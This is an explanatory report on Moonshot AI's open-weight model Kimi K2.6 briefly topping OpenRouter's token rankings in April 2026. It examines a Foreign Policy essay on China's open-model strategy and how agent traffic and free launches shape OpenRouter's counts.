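# Kimi K2.6's first place on OpenRouter and the debate over China's open-model strategy

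## Kimi K2.6, OpenRouter and open weights

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released on 20 April 2026. Anyone can download it. About a week after its release, it became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach several hundred AI models from competing companies. On 7 May, Agathe Demarais argued in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that this first place showed Western leaders were focused on the wrong competition. Demarais wrote that they were watching chips and the most powerful American models, while cheap and good-enough Chinese models could become the world's default. How much a ranking on one marketplace can show is disputed, as is whether wide use of a model gives its country of origin any power.

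The dispute is hard to follow without some technical and commercial basics, beginning with the unit that OpenRouter counts.

### Tokens, APIs and agents

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word or part of a longer one, and averages roughly three quarters of an English word. A model takes in tokens (the input, or prompt) and produces new ones (the output, or completion). Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, quoting prices per million and charging more for output than for input. OpenRouter ranks models by token volume, which is input plus output over some period.

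Most of this trade happens between programs, through APIs. An API is the interface through which a program sends a request to a model and receives an answer, for which the customer is billed. Many sellers have adopted the request format of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so a developer can often switch between companies' models by changing a web address and a model name.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and for a large model it takes racks of expensive chips. An inference provider is a company that owns or rents these chips, runs models on them and sells access. It does not need to have developed any of the models.

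An agent is a program in which a model works through many steps instead of answering once. It might read some files, run a command, look at the error message, edit the code and try again, for minutes or for days. Agents get through tokens at a rate that people typing into a chat window do not approach. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of twelve months of the platform's own traffic, puts the average agent request in October 2026 at 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human one. Agent conversations averaged 112 turns and human ones 6. (OpenRouter sorts its customers' access keys by how they behave, so a key in the agent group may still have a person watching over it.)

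Most of those tokens are repeats, because an agent typically resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at each step. Providers store text they have already processed and charge much less when it is sent again as "cached input". On OpenRouter, an average uncached input token costs the customer nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much.

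### What open weights permit

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful text. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained weights private and sells access through its own products or through services it licenses. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. When Moonshot released K2.6, it chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model's rivals. All three are closed, and all three were frontier models, meaning they were among the few most capable at the time.

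Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on hardware they choose, so their prompts never have to reach the company that made it. They can keep using a version after its maker has moved on to the next. They can also alter the model, for instance by training it further on their own documents. The American chip designer NVIDIA altered K2.6 within a month of its release. Its *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026), which went online on 13 May, is a compressed edition prepared for NVIDIA's own chips and offered for commercial use. Those who download the weights can also use the model commercially. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* (2026), the marketplace's listing for K2.6, shows 20 companies selling access to it, including Moonshot itself, the Chinese internet company Baidu and the American cloud company CoreWeave.

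These hosts run the same weights, but their speed and accuracy differ. The slowest delivered 8 tokens a second and the fastest 227. On one science test, accuracy varied by about three percentage points among the five hosts for which OpenRouter displays results. Moonshot publishes a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, that customers can use to check whether a host is running the model properly.

K2.6's weights are open, but the model is far too large for a laptop's memory. It has about a trillion parameters, which take up around 500 gigabytes even in the compact four-bit format Moonshot uses. A page for Dell customers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists the machines that suit K2.6, all of which are data-centre servers with top-end NVIDIA or AMD chips. For most people and most small firms, then, the practical benefit of open weights is being able to choose which company hosts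 the model.

"Open-weight" is a more exact term for K2.6 than "open-source", which Moonshot and much of the press use. "Open-source" comes from ordinary software, where anyone with the source code the programmers wrote can read how the program works and rebuild it from scratch. Weights are closer to the finished program. Anyone who downloads them can run and modify them, but cannot see what the model learned from or repeat the training, because developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and training code to themselves. Moonshot's licence for K2.6 covers the weights and a code repository, but the release does not include the training data.

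### Moonshot AI and the release of K2.6

Moonshot makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. It released the first of its K2 models in July 2025 and K2.5, the direct predecessor of K2.6, in January 2026. Although Moonshot gives weights away, its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million shortly before K2.6 came out, and investors valued the company at $18 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). Moonshot offered K2.6 as a download and through its website, its app, a paid API and Kimi Code, its programming assistant.

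K2.6 is a "mixture of experts", according to Moonshot AI's technical description of the download, *Kimi K2.6*. In most layers, the parameters are divided into 384 blocks, called experts, and the model uses only 8 of them for each token, plus one more that is always on. It therefore uses only 32 billion of its about 1 trillion parameters, some 3 percent, on a given token. These active parameters largely determine what the model costs to run, but a host has to keep every expert loaded in memory in case the next token needs it.

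K2.6's context window, the most text it can process at once, is 262,144 tokens, or nearly 200,000 English words. (Moonshot also writes this as 256K, counting in units of 1,024.) When the model works as an agent, the window limits how much of its own earlier work it can reread before some must be dropped. K2.6 accepts text and images, and Moonshot's own API also accepts video on an experimental basis. The model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, which can be long. For its published test results, Moonshot let the model produce up to 98,304 tokens on a single question.

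Moonshot built K2.6 for programming and for agents. Its release announcement, also titled *Kimi K2.6*, describes a job in which the model worked for more than 12 hours and made over 4,000 tool calls to speed up a small language model on a Mac from about 15 to about 193 tokens a second. Moonshot also says that one of its engineering teams left a K2.6 agent running for five days to monitor systems and respond to incidents. Moonshot chose these examples itself, so they give little indication of how often such jobs fail, but they do show the kind of customer the company had in mind.

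The feature Moonshot promoted most heavily for large jobs is the agent swarm. K2.6 breaks a task into parts, creates a sub-agent for each, coordinates them as they work in parallel, and assembles the result. A swarm can have up to 300 sub-agents taking 4,000 coordinated steps between them, up from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in K2.5. In one demonstration, Moonshot gave K2.6 a CV, and the model used 100 sub-agents to find 100 suitable jobs in California and write a tailored résumé for each. A single instruction from a person can therefore generate a very large number of requests.

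Moonshot released K2.6 under what it calls a Modified MIT License. The standard MIT licence, among the most permissive in software, lets people use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added one condition, which dates from the first K2 model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reprints it and calls the result "janky". Any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display the model's name ("Kimi K2" in the original text) on its user interface once it has over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue. The condition does not require payment. The revenue threshold is also high, equivalent to $240 million a year, more than twice the revenue figure that Moonshot itself had just passed.

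### OpenRouter

Alex Atallah founded OpenRouter in early 2023. It sells the convenience of using more than 400 models through one account, one API and one bill, and makes no leading model of its own.

A developer's program sends OpenRouter a prompt and the name of a model. If several providers host that model, OpenRouter picks one. By default it balances price and speed, but the developer can ask for the cheapest or fastest provider or exclude some providers. If the chosen provider returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next. Over one 24-hour period in late 2026, 99.91 percent of requests for K2.6 on OpenRouter succeeded, and the company calculates that without rerouting the figure would have been 94.48 percent. The provider then reports how many tokens it processed, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from credit the developer bought in advance. By default, OpenRouter records the time, the model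 and the token counts, but not the text.

OpenRouter adds nothing to the providers' prices. Instead, it charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit, with a minimum of 80 cents. Someone who buys $100 of credit pays a $5.50 fee and can then spend the full $100. Customers who already have an account with a provider can route their requests through OpenRouter under that account. On the pay-as-you-go plan, this is free up to $25,000 of usage a month, with a 5 percent fee on anything above that. Either way, OpenRouter's income depends on how much money its customers spend, so a token from a cheap model earns it less than a token from an expensive one.

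OpenRouter's customers are mainly people and companies that build software. It claimed over 8 million users in May 2026, from AI start-ups to large enterprises, and over 10 million developers and companies by August. Cleary Gottlieb's *OpenRouter to Sell to Stripe* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented the company, names NVIDIA, the video-call company Zoom and Lovable among its customers. Much of the traffic comes from ready-made agents that run on whichever model the user selects. The four public applications that send K2.6 the most tokens are all agents. One of them is Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for programmers. An application and the model it runs can therefore come from rival companies in different countries.

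OpenRouter raised $113 million in May 2026 (OpenRouter, 2026). CapitalG, a growth fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round, and NVIDIA's venture arm took part, so some of the money came from groups with their own models on the marketplace. The round reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it for more than $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), though neither company published the terms. OpenRouter had about 90 employees at the time. When it announced the sale, OpenRouter (2026) promised to keep treating all models equally and publishing data on how people use them. Stripe completed the purchase in November (Stripe Japan, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026).

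### Chronology

- **20 April 2026:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.6.
- **By about 28 April:** K2.6 reaches first place on OpenRouter.
- **7 May:** *Foreign Policy* publishes Demarais's essay.
- **July:** Moonshot launches a larger successor, Kimi K3. Its weights follow on 27 July.
- **Week to 7 December:** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is seventh, and K2.6 is no longer in the top ten.

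## The Foreign Policy argument, step by step

Demarais is a senior policy fellow for geoeconomics and technology at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Demarais opens the *Foreign Policy* essay *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) by claiming that Kimi K2.6 had been the most widely used AI in the world for the previous two weeks. Demarais supposes that people in America or Europe would name ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini instead.

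The title is bolder than the text. In the text, Western policymakers and chief executives "could be fixating on the wrong race" while China builds an ecosystem of open models that are cheap and good enough for most purposes. By the time Western capitals notice, those models "may well have become global standards", and even better technology might not displace them. That is a claim about a risk, and it needs a good deal less evidence than the claim that China is already winning. (Editors often write headlines, so the difference may not be Demarais's doing.)

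The risk is real only if several things are true. Most of the figures behind them appear in *美媒:中国正如何赢得全球人工智能竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay. The state broadcaster's global news service compiled the summary, and the news site Huanqiu carried it on 11 May.

### The ranking, the price and the chips

K2.6 did lead OpenRouter, but within a sentence Demarais goes from its lead on that one marketplace to calling it the most widely used AI in the world. Supporting the larger claim would require token counts from the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, from the big cloud companies, and from Chinese apps. The claim fails if OpenRouter handles only a tiny share of the world's traffic, or if its customers choose models differently from everyone else. K2.6 was also only 17 days old when the essay came out, so its time in first place could not show whether developers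 would keep using it. Still, the ranking only illustrates the argument, and the case for cheap open models would be much the same if K2.6 had come fifth.

Value for money matters more to the argument. According to Huanqiu's summary, K2.6 matches Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on industry benchmarks but costs about $4 per million output tokens, six to eight times less than the other two. That would put the American models at roughly $24 to $32. A company running hundreds of agents would notice the difference, even if an individual user hardly would.

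Demarais applies two standards of quality here, and they need different evidence. If K2.6 equals the best American models, independent testers who run all three on the same work should find no gap. If it is only "good enough for most use cases", a gap is acceptable as long as it rarely shows in ordinary jobs, and the evidence would be whether companies that switch get usable results. Moonshot's own comparison was more modest than the one in the summary, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models it chose were each a version older. Under either standard, the relevant price is that of a finished job. A model that needs three times as many tokens, or that fails and has to start over, loses much of a sixfold discount.

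The essay's other main example is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Demarais describes it as fast becoming the default for organisations that run models on their own machines, with more than half of the world's open-model downloads by March 2026. In November 2025, Singapore's government announced that it would build its national AI model on Qwen. Qwen's adoption supports the argument better than the OpenRouter ranking does, because people who have built something on a downloaded model have a reason to stay with it. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one could be a student's afternoon experiment or the start of a service with a million customers. Surveys of what companies and public bodies run would settle the matter. Counts of the models that others have built from Qwen also help, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that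 advises the US Congress, puts these at over 100,000 on Hugging Face.

Demarais then turns this observation about the market into a criticism of Western policy. Demarais grants that American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies and slow those companies down. But if China is offering wide access and low cost, its companies "do not need the latest chips to win the global AI race". Open weights help with part of this, because a host in another country can run a Chinese model on chips that the controls keep from its maker.

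Keeping a model good enough is the harder part, because customers expect more as American models improve, and a Chinese developer has to stay within a tolerable distance of them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, listed the likely ways Chinese laboratories have kept up: more efficient models, smuggled chips, access to computing power abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan shares much of Demarais's outlook, but his list is awkward for the claim about chips. Demarais is right if the laboratories kept up mainly through efficiency, but if they relied mainly on smuggling and distillation, China's cheap models still depend indirectly on advanced chips and frontier models.

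### Why the Global South

Demarais expects the contest over defaults to take place mainly in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Huanqiu's summary gives three reasons Chinese models have the advantage there.

Demarais first argues that American models cost too much for developing economies to use on a large scale. A test of this claim would examine what ministries, companies and developers in those countries actually pay, counting free versions of American chatbots and server rental as well as list prices. Jane Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, does describe the choice of model as a practical matter for African developers, who consider affordability among other things.

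Demarais's next reason is language and local knowledge. American models learn largely from Western data, so they often misunderstand local contexts elsewhere. A country can download a Chinese open model and train it further on its own data, and one model adapted this way with African data now handles 20 African languages. But any open-weight model offers this advantage, whether or not it is Chinese. Anyone can also download Google's Gemma, OpenAI's open models and NVIDIA's Nemotron, which Chan names as exceptions to the American habit of keeping models closed. Demarais replies in effect that Western open models cover the languages of the Global South only patchily. Side-by-side tests in Hausa or Swahili would show whether that is true, provided they include unadapted closed American models, because a strong enough model may not need adapting.

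The remaining reason is political. Demarais argues that Washington presents AI as a national security contest it has to win, and has little to offer third countries that want something inexpensive and good enough. The description of Washington is fair. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), published four months before Demarais's essay, makes the same complaint about the Trump administration's AI action plan, which treats the technology as a race with one finish line and one winner. But this may not lose America any customers, since a minister may resent the rhetoric and still buy the product. Good evidence for the argument would be a government that chose a Chinese model and cited the lack of an American offer. The argument would weaken as soon as Washington made a serious offer.

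Singapore is a poor example for this part of the argument because it is one of the richest countries in the world. Its choice of Qwen is better evidence that governments value a model they can adapt than that they cannot afford the alternative.

### From default to standard

Demarais's whole argument depends on its last step. If a country can drop a Chinese model as easily as it adopted it, Western governments lose little by arriving late, so the argument requires early choices to last and to have effects beyond the choice itself. According to the summary, China's investment in AI is a long-term strategy whose clear final aim is for its models to become the global standard and so shape what that standard is.

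Writers who draw this link mean different things by "standard". Semafor's *Token diplomacy* compares AI with solar panels and electric vehicles, where a flood of cheap Chinese goods set an industry's de facto standards. A commentary in War on the Rocks is about norms for how countries develop and use AI. It describes a Chinese vice minister promoting China's role in United Nations frameworks, and warns that the spread of low-cost Chinese models "risks entrenching Chinese standards". After the release of Kimi K3 in July, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connected the appeal of such models with China's creation of new international bodies, through which China hopes to set norms with countries in the Global South. Chinmayi Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes a more commercial mechanism, modelled on the telecoms company Huawei: giving the weights away, selling the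 products around them, and profiting from the customer's dependence.

Popularity alone brings about none of these. A government can run Qwen in its tax office and still vote against China at the United Nations. The common API request format, an important software standard, comes from OpenAI, an American company. Because many models share that format, it is easy to switch away from a Chinese one.

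Evidence that organisations stay with a Chinese model after a better one appears at a similar price would support Demarais's claim. They might stay because they have retrained the model on their own records or signed a long contract with a Chinese cloud company. Rapid switching would count against the claim only if customers moved to a non-Chinese model. K2.6 had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten by early December, but a DeepSeek model was in first place, so developers who had left K2.6 were still using Chinese models.

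The essay ends by demanding that Western policymakers stop focusing on the competition between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and work out what AI they can offer the Global South before emerging markets settle on a default. This demand requires much less certainty than the claim in the title. A fair chance that defaults will form and last would be enough to justify it, even if K2.6's weeks at the top meant nothing.

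### How Chinese media relayed it

Huanqiu's summary is the most substantial direct response to the essay and is accurate on the whole, but its departures from the original all favour China. Demarais wrote that Chinese models may well become global standards, whereas the summary opens with the view that China is building a very different ecosystem and will win the global AI race because of it. The summary also omits Demarais's admission that export controls do slow Chinese companies. The headline attributes the argument to "US media", which is true of the magazine but leaves out that the author works for a European think tank. The summary keeps some of the essay's caution at the end, where it says that the most advanced chips "may" not be able to win the real race.

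Chinese state-linked media also used OpenRouter's tables for the same purpose, independently of Demarais. In August, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top four places on the marketplace and six of the top ten. It counted 34.25 trillion tokens in a week for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones. The newspaper quoted an industry analyst, Xiang Ligang, who took the ranking as a sign of growing adoption among developers worldwide. Demarais makes the same leap from one marketplace to the world. The article's figures also show that American usage more than doubled that week while Chinese usage rose by 22 percent, but its headline and opening mention only the Chinese lead. Three weeks earlier, another Global Times piece, *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), had greeted Kimi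 K3 as part of "the triumph of open-source principles" and a gain for the whole world.

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Demarais's essay. Critics have objected in print to the wider view it reflects, and several of them hold some version of that view themselves.

### Other versions of the diffusion argument

According to that wider view, called the diffusion argument, the country whose AI is most widely used gains more than the country with the most capable model. The argument predates Demarais's version. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned in July 2025 that "good enough" and cheaper Chinese AI might become the default choice in much of the world, especially the Global South. By July 2026 the idea had reached ordinary news coverage. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described a threat to turn America's best models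 into expensive niche products. People who make the argument disagree about what China stands to gain and whether anyone planned the spread of its AI.

Chan makes a broader argument than Demarais and concedes more. In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) and in testimony to a congressional committee that April, Chan described Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical things such as cars and robots. China would therefore get much of the benefit at home, in factories and hospitals, whatever developers in Nairobi or Jakarta decide. Chan also told the committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier, and that American companies earned far more from theirs. Four of those American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion over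 three years. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the pursuit of human-level AI mattered.

Demarais suspects that the West is watching the wrong race, while Chan sees several races and wants America to compete in more of them. Chan would keep the export controls as a partial solution and pay American laboratories to release strong open models. After Kimi K3 came out, Chan (2026) wrote in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that Chinese models offer something like 90 percent of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

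In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Prince Osaji (2026) gives the Chinese state the central role in the spread of Chinese open models. Beijing controls where new data centres go, pools computing power so that companies can use idle machines, and steers heavy computing work to western provinces where electricity is easier to get. In Osaji's account, these measures lower costs enough that companies can afford to give models away, which leads to wide use abroad. The argument is weakest on how much of the savings to credit to the government, because Osaji's own examples include model designs that need less computing, such as the mixture of experts that K2.6 uses, and private laboratories developed those.

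*China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, in the technology newsletter aiproem, rejects the idea of a government grand strategy altogether. It argues that Chinese companies publish weights because they are short of chips and capital and expect to profit from applications. An essay in Fortune (2026) gives a similar explanation and adds that profits in China's home market are small. A writer in American Affairs thinks Americans are too quick to treat this approach as second best, and suggests that the Chinese state sincerely believes open models and practical uses are the better course.

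Demarais focuses on global standards, while Luong focuses on China's hold on industry. In Luong's account, wide use leads to improvements, improvements attract more users, and this cycle strengthens that hold. Demarais addresses the "West" as a whole, but Marielle Düh, in the Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race*, asks how Europe can deal with China while depending less on foreign superpowers in general, including America.

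All of these versions assume that good Chinese models will stay open, and the most damaging doubt is about that assumption. President Xi Jinping has promised to deepen open-source cooperation around the world, and a government policy document states that AI must not become a game for the rich. Yet The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* points out that Alibaba has kept the latest Qwen models closed. Qwen is Demarais's best evidence that a Chinese default is forming, and countries that build on it may find that the free versions no longer keep up.

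## How OpenRouter counts usage and what put Kimi K2.6 first

K2.6 did reach first place on OpenRouter, as Demarais's essay says in its opening. But OpenRouter's measure favours models that run agents, and the competition in late April was unusually weak. Another Chinese model had overtaken K2.6 by about 2 May, five days before the essay came out.

### What OpenRouter adds up

For each request that K2.6 answers, OpenRouter adds the input and output tokens to the model's total for the day, whichever company hosted it. OpenRouter says its weekly ranking adds up the last seven complete days, so the ranking changes daily. It leaves out requests that customers and applications choose to keep private.

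OpenRouter counts all tokens equally, whether the model reads or writes them and whether they are free or paid. Cached input counts too, though it costs much less. According to *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), by the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, cached text made up about 90 percent of one popular DeepSeek model's volume in September. OpenRouter warns that the ranking doesn't measure users or spending.

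OpenRouter ranks each variant of a model separately, so the free and paid versions of a model have their own rows. It does not combine a company's models into one row.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. OpenRouter uses the count each provider reports, so the same document can come to more tokens on one model than on another. According to its documentation, tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. This hardly matters when one model has twice the volume of the next, but it can affect the order of models with similar volumes.

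Counting requests instead of tokens changes the ranking. In the week beginning 2 November 2026, OpenAI's models received 19.3 percent of the text requests on OpenRouter, second only to DeepSeek's. In the token ranking from about the same time, OpenAI's highest-ranked model was sixth. Such differences arise mainly because some requests are far longer than others, and the long ones mostly come from agents.

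### Why agents dominate the total

Imagine an agent that fixes a bug in 50 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of context, made up of its instructions, descriptions of its tools and a few files. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, some written by the model and some returned by the commands it runs. Because the agent sends everything back to the model each time, the model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 11,000 at the second and 59,000 at the fiftieth. In total it reads:

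50 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 500,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,725,000 tokens

So OpenRouter would record 1,725,000 input tokens for a job whose last context holds 59,000, about 29 times as many. The model's own output could add at most 50,000. The effect is stronger in longer jobs because the number of tokens from rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the same agent took 100 steps, twice as many, it would read 5,950,000 tokens, nearly three and a half times as many.

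Real jobs are about this size. OpenCode, a coding agent that publishes usage statistics, recorded 192,850 completed sessions with K2.6 between 17 July and 10 September 2026, averaging 2.7 million tokens each. Providers had already processed 91 percent of the input. The real sessions were somewhat less repetitive than the invented example, where that share could reach 97 percent because only 59,000 of the tokens are new.

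The average request in the example has 34,500 tokens of input, while the actual average for agents on OpenRouter in October 2026 was 86,200. One run of the example agent would add as many tokens to a model's total as about 490 average human requests of 3,500 tokens each.

Input made up 99 percent of agents' tokens that month, by OpenRouter's count. In November 2026, access keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79 percent of the platform's tokens but only 21 percent of its requests. Agents' share of tokens had been 19 percent in December 2025. They passed human users in tokens in the first week of February 2026, less than three months before K2.6 came out.

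K2.6's traffic was also mostly input from the start. On one day around its launch, OpenRouter recorded 15.5 billion input tokens for the model and about 0.3 billion output tokens. Nearly all the tokens that put K2.6 first were input, and judging by how agents work, much of that input was text already sent in earlier requests.

### The week to 28 April

On 28 April, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* showed K2.6 in first place with 1.88 trillion tokens for the week. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1.35 trillion, DeepSeek V3.2 had 1.24 trillion and Claude Opus 4.7 had 1.17 trillion. K2.6 led by 39 percent, which is probably too much for different ways of counting tokens to explain. Those differences could explain the much smaller gaps between the models in sixth, seventh and eighth place, which had 775, 764 and 762 billion.

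Moonshot was almost certainly not the most-used developer, though. Anthropic's three models in the top ten processed a combined 3.18 trillion tokens. To match that, Moonshot would have needed at least two more models just outside the top ten, each processing nearly as many tokens as the tenth-place model's 656 billion.

The ranking also showed that K2.6's use had grown by 7,683 percent. That number is nearly meaningless because it compares a full week with the model's first day or two. K2.6 was released on 20 April, one of the last two days of the preceding seven-day period. The percentage implies that it processed about 24 billion tokens in that period.

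Other launches produced similar figures. In February, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was new, OpenRouter showed it growing by 7,597 percent. It was in tenth place, with less than a quarter of the tokens K2.6 later processed in its winning week. In May, the paid version of a Tencent model showed growth of 1,112,147 percent because it had processed only about 117 million tokens the week before.

K2.6's share of the platform's usage is more informative. OpenRouter's customers used 20.6 trillion tokens in the week of 13 to 19 April, according to the news site Coinlive. If the total was about the same a week later, when K2.6 came first, the model had 9 percent of it. Traffic may have returned to the 27 trillion tokens a week of early April, in which case K2.6's share was 7 percent.

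Such a share was enough for first place because usage of the models that had led in the spring had fallen sharply. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) put MiMo-V2-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, in first place around 1 April with 4.65 trillion tokens a week. Digital Applied is a marketing agency, so its exact figure needs some caution, but Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* also ranked MiMo-V2-Pro first in March. By the week of 13 to 19 April, the model's usage had fallen to 1.15 trillion tokens.

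Alibaba's free version of Qwen3.6 Plus fell even faster. It led the week of 30 March to 5 April with 4.6 trillion tokens, according to *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. On one Saturday it processed over 1.4 trillion tokens, a platform record at the time and about three-quarters of the 1.88 trillion that K2.6 later processed in its winning week. Two weeks later it was not among the top nine models. K2.6's winning total would have placed it second or third in Qwen's best week.

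### Launches, free tokens and agents

Free access had helped several of the earlier leaders. MiniMax M2.5, from a Shanghai company, reached first place in February with 2.45 trillion tokens a week, a rise of nearly 200 percent. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) attributes this partly to free access through two coding agents, Kilo Code and Cline. The version of Qwen3.6 Plus that led in early April was also free, as its name in the ranking shows. An agent running overnight on a free model can add millions of tokens to that model's count at no token cost to the agent's owner.

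There is less evidence that K2.6 was given away. The entry that ranked first lacks the "(free)" label that OpenRouter attaches to free variants, and by early May developers were paying for the model. An early copy of its OpenRouter page shows a price of zero, but this might reflect a brief promotion or a blank field.

Novelty helped Kimi K2.6 reach first place. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's weekly data, found that new models attract large-scale testing, after which their token use surges. In *Model Roundup*, a developer who follows the rankings every week writes that a model's use usually jumps at launch, levels off after a few weeks and then slowly declines as newer models arrive. An agent's owner can easily switch models, and a single trial can use millions of tokens.

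OpenRouter's list of top applications on 28 April shows which applications could have done this. The top four were all agents: OpenClaw with 307 billion tokens, Kilo Code with 207 billion, Hermes Agent with 192 billion and Claude Code with 131 billion. Together they used 84 percent of the tokens of the ten listed applications. The list includes only applications that agree to tracking and covers their use of all models, so it cannot show how much of K2.6's traffic came from each. But it is consistent with the later listing for K2.6 itself, where the top four applications are also agents.

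*Model Roundup* reports that by early May developers were using K2.6 for bulk coding jobs, such as moving a codebase from one framework to another, generating tests and converting file formats, while keeping Claude for work where mistakes would be serious. This is one blogger's reading of developer forums, and it may not describe the typical customer. But relatively few people running such jobs would produce a lot of tokens.

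It is hard to say how much of the 1.88 trillion tokens came from testing and how much from regular work, but two weeks later K2.6's usage was still 81 percent of that total. MiMo-V2-Pro and the free Qwen model kept less of their traffic after their peaks. This suggests that a good part of K2.6's traffic was regular work.

### What displaced K2.6

Tencent launched Hy3 Preview on 22 April, two days after K2.6, and made it free until 8 May. By about 2 May the model ranked first, with 2.15 trillion tokens a week.

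K2.6 therefore led for a week at most. At its average of roughly 270 billion tokens a day, it would have needed about five days after its release to pass Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Demarais wrote on 7 May that K2.6 had been the most-used model for two weeks, it had probably been second for several days. This barely weakens the essay's larger argument, since the model that overtook it was also Chinese and free.

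On 12 May, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* listed the free Hy3 Preview first with 2.07 trillion tokens and K2.6 second with 1.53 trillion. K2.6 could still have been ranked first on paid use alone, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1.49 trillion. The free offer had ended by then, and the paid version of Hy3 Preview was already fifth with 1.3 trillion tokens, so Tencent had kept a fair number of the developers it attracted with free tokens.

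K2.6 then fell in the ranking. Axios reported that Chinese models held the top five places in mid-July, but these came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and none from Moonshot. By September, K2.6's token volume on OpenCode had dropped by 77 percent, and the model ranked 28th there with 0.1 percent of the tokens.

American models could still come first in a given week. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led the calendar week that ended on 13 September, although Tencent's Hy4 preview had led the seven days to 9 September, with 19.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led the week of 5 to 11 October, according to Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. By late October a revised version, V4.1 Flash 1017, had replaced it in first place. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) noted that by 22 November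 the two had been first and second for five weeks running. V4.1 Flash 1017 was still first in the week to 7 December.

The table lists some of the weekly leaders and, where a total is available, their share of all tokens on OpenRouter. The total for early April comes from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026).

| Week | Model in first place | Tokens | Share of platform | Source |
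|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 December 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI, US) | 0.65 trillion | 12% | OpenRouter |
| 30 March–5 April 2026 | Qwen3.6 Plus, free (Alibaba, China) | 4.6 trillion | 17% | CCPIT, Yang |
| To 28 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, China) | 1.88 trillion | 7–9% (estimate) | OpenRouter, Coinlive |
| To 12 May | Hy3 Preview, free (Tencent, China) | 2.07 trillion | not available | OpenRouter |
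| 7–13 September | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI, US) | 18.2 trillion | 14% | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek, China) | 41 trillion | 24% | Chu |
| 16–22 November | V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek, China) | 65 trillion | 31% | Yicai Global |

Of the leaders in the table for which a total exists, K2.6 has the smallest share. OpenRouter has since grown so much that K2.6's winning total would no longer put it in the top ten. In early November the tenth-place model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, processed 4.39 trillion tokens in a week, more than twice as many as K2.6 did when it came first.

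Free offers still move the ranking at this larger scale. In late October, a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash jumped to fourth place on OpenRouter with 12.6 trillion tokens. In the early November ranking, the free version was no longer in the top ten, and the paid version was ninth with 4.66 trillion.

### The run of Chinese leads

News reports about OpenRouter often compare the combined volume of Chinese models with that of American ones. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models led by this measure for the 30th week in a row, Yicai Global reported. That means the run began in the week of 27 April to 3 May.

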